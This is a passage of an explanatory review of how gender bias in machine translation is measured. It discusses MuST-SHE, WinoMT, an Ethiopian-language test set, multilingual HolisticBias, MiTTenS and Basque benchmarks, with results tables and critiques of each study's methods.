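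The 2022 study also labelled MuST-SHE's 6,031 gendered words by part of speech. Nouns accounted for 1,297 of them (22%), and about 70% of those nouns were occupations. Occupation nouns, which are what WinoMT tests, therefore make up roughly 15% of the gendered words in these talks. Verbs made up 31% of the gendered words in Italian but 5% in Spanish, so the words an occupation test misses also vary by language.

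The researchers compared several speech translation systems. For those trained on the smaller dataset with ordinary word fragments, the results were:

| Feminine / masculine accuracy | Nouns | Verbs | Descriptive adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.1% / 89.0% | 44.4% / 93.8% | 57.4% / 80.0% |
| French | 16.4% / 93.5% | 51.3% / 79.8% | 50.6% / 78.6% |
| Italian | 28.6% / 92.2% | 63.7% / 83.7% | 62.0% / 76.7% |

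Nouns had by far the largest gap in every language. Word counts don't seem to explain this. Feminine nouns weren't consistently the rarest feminine words in the training data, or the most outnumbered by their masculine forms. Savoldi and colleagues suspect that the systems rely on stereotypes about professions. An occupation test therefore measures the words that systems handle worst, and it can overstate the bias in ordinary text.

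An occupation test can exaggerate progress for the same reason. The Italian system in the table had an accuracy of 52.3% on all feminine words. If fine-tuning on a list of professions raised its accuracy on feminine nouns from 28.6% to 80% and changed nothing else, an occupation test would show a gain of 51 points. But nouns are only 17% of the gendered words in the Italian part of the corpus. If they make up the same share of the words scored, accuracy on all feminine words would rise by about 9 points (0.17 × 51), to 61%.

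The gain could be larger if the model learned something general from the professions. Saunders and Byrne's fine-tuning also helped with professions it hadn't included, though less so in Hebrew. But they tested only occupation nouns, so we can't tell from their results whether the system also improved on sentences without them, such as "I am tired". Stanovsky and colleagues warned in 2019 that WinoMT would probably be easy to overfit. A project that fine-tunes on a list of professions should test on sentences that don't mention professions.

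A noun's gender is a good guide to the gender of its article and adjective, so checking only the noun misses few agreement errors, at least in these three languages. Savoldi and colleagues marked 1,080 phrases whose words had to share a gender. Among those the program could match, at most 1.5% mixed masculine and feminine forms, or one or two cases per system. When a system got a phrase about a woman wrong, it nearly always made the whole phrase masculine.

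This may not hold elsewhere, for two reasons. The phrases were mostly short, and the researchers point out that Spanish, French and Italian make little use of agreement between distant words. The systems had also learned from text whose agreement was largely intact, whereas models trained on badly swapped sentences can learn broken agreement, as Zmigrod and colleagues' *El ingeniera* showed. WinoMT's shortcut is therefore least safe for systems that have just been trained on generated data to reduce their bias.

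### A test for three Ethiopian languages

Sewunetie and colleagues built a test set for Amharic, Tigrinya and Afan Oromo with 2,400 English sentences, half with masculine and half with feminine references. They took 130 sentences from SimpleGEN and 192 from WinoMT, both existing sets. Ten paid freelancers wrote the other 2,078, using 108 professions from Ethiopian Civil Service Commission job titles and GPT-3.5 suggestions. Six experts per language translated the sentences, and two professional linguists checked the translations.

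Eighteen paid experts per language judged Google Translate's output. Each expert read 400 sentences. Three experts judged each sentence, and the majority decided whether it counted as biased.

| | Afan Oromo | Tigrinya | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged biased | 92.96% | 80.96% | 72.50% |
| The same figure in sentences | 2,231 | 1,943 | 1,740 |
| Problem with the word for the profession | 44% | 35% | 19% |
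| BLEU | 22.96 | 16.00 | 16.13 |

The paper's results section describes the first row as the share of "respondents" who observed bias, but its conclusion describes it as the share of translations. The row almost certainly counts sentences, because each percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 2,400 and a group of 18 people couldn't produce 92.96%. The conclusion also mentions the open NLLB model, but the experts judged only Google Translate.

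More seriously, the shares are too high to be simple rates of wrong gender. A system that made everyone masculine would get the 1,200 feminine sentences wrong and the 1,200 masculine ones right, an error rate of 50%. The judges marked 2,231 Afan Oromo sentences as biased, which must include at least 1,031 of the masculine ones. The minimum is 743 in Tigrinya and 540 in Amharic. Neither a masculine default nor random guessing can produce these counts. Either Google Translate reversed people's gender in most sentences, or the judges also counted something other than wrong gender.

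The instructions make the second explanation more likely. The judges were told to check whether the translated gender matched the English, but not how to mark a translation that showed no gender. The paper also equates "no bias" with a correct translation when describing the results, so some judges may have marked other mistakes as bias.

The strangest result is that Afan Oromo scored worst although it marks gender on the fewest words. The paper doesn't explain why. Poor translation overall is an unlikely reason, since Google Translate had its highest BLEU score in Afan Oromo. Problems with the word for the profession may be part of the reason, because the languages rank in the same order for these problems as for bias. A language that often leaves gender unmarked would also produce more translations that the instructions didn't clearly cover. Neither factor can account for the whole result.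 The experts judged 421 Afan Oromo sentences free of translation problems but only 169 free of bias, so they must have found at least 252 sentences biased but otherwise sound.

The test set is still valuable, because it has human translations of sentences with a stated gender in three languages that had almost no such data. In a new round of judging, judges could rate separately whether the gender is right, wrong or unmarked. The present percentages shouldn't serve as a baseline for mitigation, because a later system could score better just by translating job titles more accurately.

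### Six million sentences from templates

Translating a large test by hand is expensive, so Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, had linguists translate the parts from which its sentences are built. They extended HolisticBias, an English dataset that combines sentence patterns with nouns and nearly 600 descriptions of people, covering 13 characteristics such as age, religion and disability. An earlier multilingual version had 325 sentences in 55 languages, and the new one has about six million in eight languages, including English.

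The method separates a sentence such as "It's hard being a deaf kid" into a pattern, a descriptor and a noun:

1. Linguists translate the pattern once for each gender the language needs, leaving labelled gaps. Spanish has one version with *un* and one with *una*.
2. They translate each descriptor in all its forms. "Deaf" becomes *sordo*, *sorda*, *sordos* and *sordas*, while "hard-of-hearing" needs only *con sordera*.
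3. A program fills the gaps with every combination whose gender and number match, such as *Es difícil ser un pibe sordo* and *Es difícil ser una piba sorda*.

The labels supply the information that Zmigrod and colleagues' program had to infer, so no parser is needed. The English set combines 28 patterns, 514 descriptors and 64 nouns into 300,752 sentences. Lists of translated nouns already existed, so the linguists had to translate only the 542 patterns and descriptors, although many needed several forms.

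Tan and colleagues used the set to test an NLLB translation model. For translation into English, they compared source sentences that differed only in gender, and the masculine ones scored 3.88 chrF points higher on average. For translation out of English, the source sentences were ambiguous, and the output scored 12.24 points higher against masculine reference translations than against feminine ones. The second gap reflects the model's default gender, since either gender would have been acceptable.

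These gaps were measured on much less varied text than the total of six million sentences suggests. More than half of the collection is in Indonesian and Vietnamese, which have no separate masculine and feminine forms in these patterns. The gender tests also required nouns that can be masculine or feminine in every gendered language covered, which left only "veteran" and "kid", with 12,628 sentences between them. A model could do much better on these tests by learning the feminine forms of those two nouns.

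The method doesn't suit every grammar either. German adjectives take different endings depending on the preceding article, so the program would need extra rules, and some Thai plurals came out with a repeated word. For Amharic, linguists would need separate patterns wherever a verb agrees with the person described, and four for a sentence like "The nurse helped the doctor". Writing these patterns would still take far less work than translating every sentence, and it would produce the verb forms that occupation lists leave out.

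### High averages and weak spots

*MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) covers more languages with far fewer sentences. It contains about 3,600 passages for translation between English and 26 languages, including Amharic, Afan Oromo, Bengali and Lingala. In every passage, the source states the person's gender. For example, one Afan Oromo passage means "Sarah is my aunt. I really like her jokes."

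For translation into English, each passage has only one gendered person, so a program can score the output by looking for "he" or "she". The researchers tested seven systems in December 2023 and reported both overall accuracy and the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender, language and type of passage:

| | Overall | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.1% | 66.7% |
| PaLM 2 (text-bison-001) | 99.0% | 71.4% |
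| NLLB-200 (600 million parameters) | 98.0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.9% | 42.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.7% | 14.3% |

All the systems did worse on passages that required "she" than on those that required "he". Spanish passages that reveal the person's gender only at the end were one difficult type, because the English translation has to begin with "he" or "she". The lowest scores may come from very small groups, though. Nearly all are multiples of one seventh, as they would be if each group had seven passages. The four languages with the least digital text have only 108 passages between them.

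These results can be reconciled with the Ethiopian ones because the two tests measure opposite directions of translation, and gender is easier to get right in English. MiTTenS has 1,888 passages for translation out of English, the direction that gives small languages the most trouble, but the output has no automatic scores, so people have to judge it.

### Tests that assume American jobs

WinoMT's US labour statistics make sense for a test of English, but the stereotypes they reflect may not hold elsewhere. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, the most careful attempt at adaptation, introduced two tests for Basque in 2026.

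The first, WinoMTeus, has 1,827 Basque sentences, fewer than half as many as WinoMT. Basque has no gendered pronouns, so the "he" and "she" versions of an English sentence became the same Basque sentence, and the researchers removed the duplicates. They also corrected errors in the original, compiled a glossary of 78 occupations and changed details such as currencies and emergency numbers. Fifteen systems then translated the sentences into Spanish, and 14 of them also translated them into French. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the job titles from the translations, with 95.5% accuracy in a manual check of 100 sentences. A language model can therefore replace the alignment program if it handles the target language well.

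Every system favoured masculine forms. The researchers compared each occupation's share of feminine translations with the share of women in that job in the Basque Country. The correlation for translation into Spanish was highest for GPT-5, at 0.49, and lowest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.07. Adapting the larger Llama model to Basque raised its correlation from 0.22 to 0.41.

They also calculated how far each occupation's masculine share exceeded the one in the labour statistics:

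score = masculine share in translations / share of men in the job − 1

A score of 0 means that the share of masculine forms equals the share of men in the job statistics, and 1 means that it is twice as large. The highest average score in Spanish was 23.4, for housekeepers, compared with 5.9 for hairdressers. But scores aren't comparable across jobs, and the housekeepers' score is higher mainly because so few men do the job. Men are 3.5% of housekeepers and 13.8% of hairdressers, so a system that always used masculine forms would score 27.6 and 6.2 respectively.

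Labour statistics are also a questionable target. A system that made all nurses women and all mechanics men could correlate highly with them, which counts as good alignment here, even though it would be following the stereotypes that WinoMT penalises. The two tests differ because WinoMT's sentences mostly state the gender and the Basque ones don't.

The second test, FLORES+Gender, reverses the direction. It compares translations into Basque from masculine and feminine versions of the same text, with 363 sentences in Spanish and 155 in English. Most differences in chrF were below one point and not statistically significant. Basque usually doesn't need to show the person's gender, so the result is weak evidence about translation into languages that do.

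Using local statistics solves one problem with WinoMT, which counts a female doctor as anti-stereotypical even in translations into Slavic languages, where she may fit the local stereotype. In the original WinoMT results, Google Translate's stereotype gap was 11.4 points in Russian and 21.3 in Spanish. The Russian system may have relied less on stereotypes, or its stronger masculine default may have hidden their effect. It may also have followed Russian stereotypes that an American list of jobs doesn't reflect.
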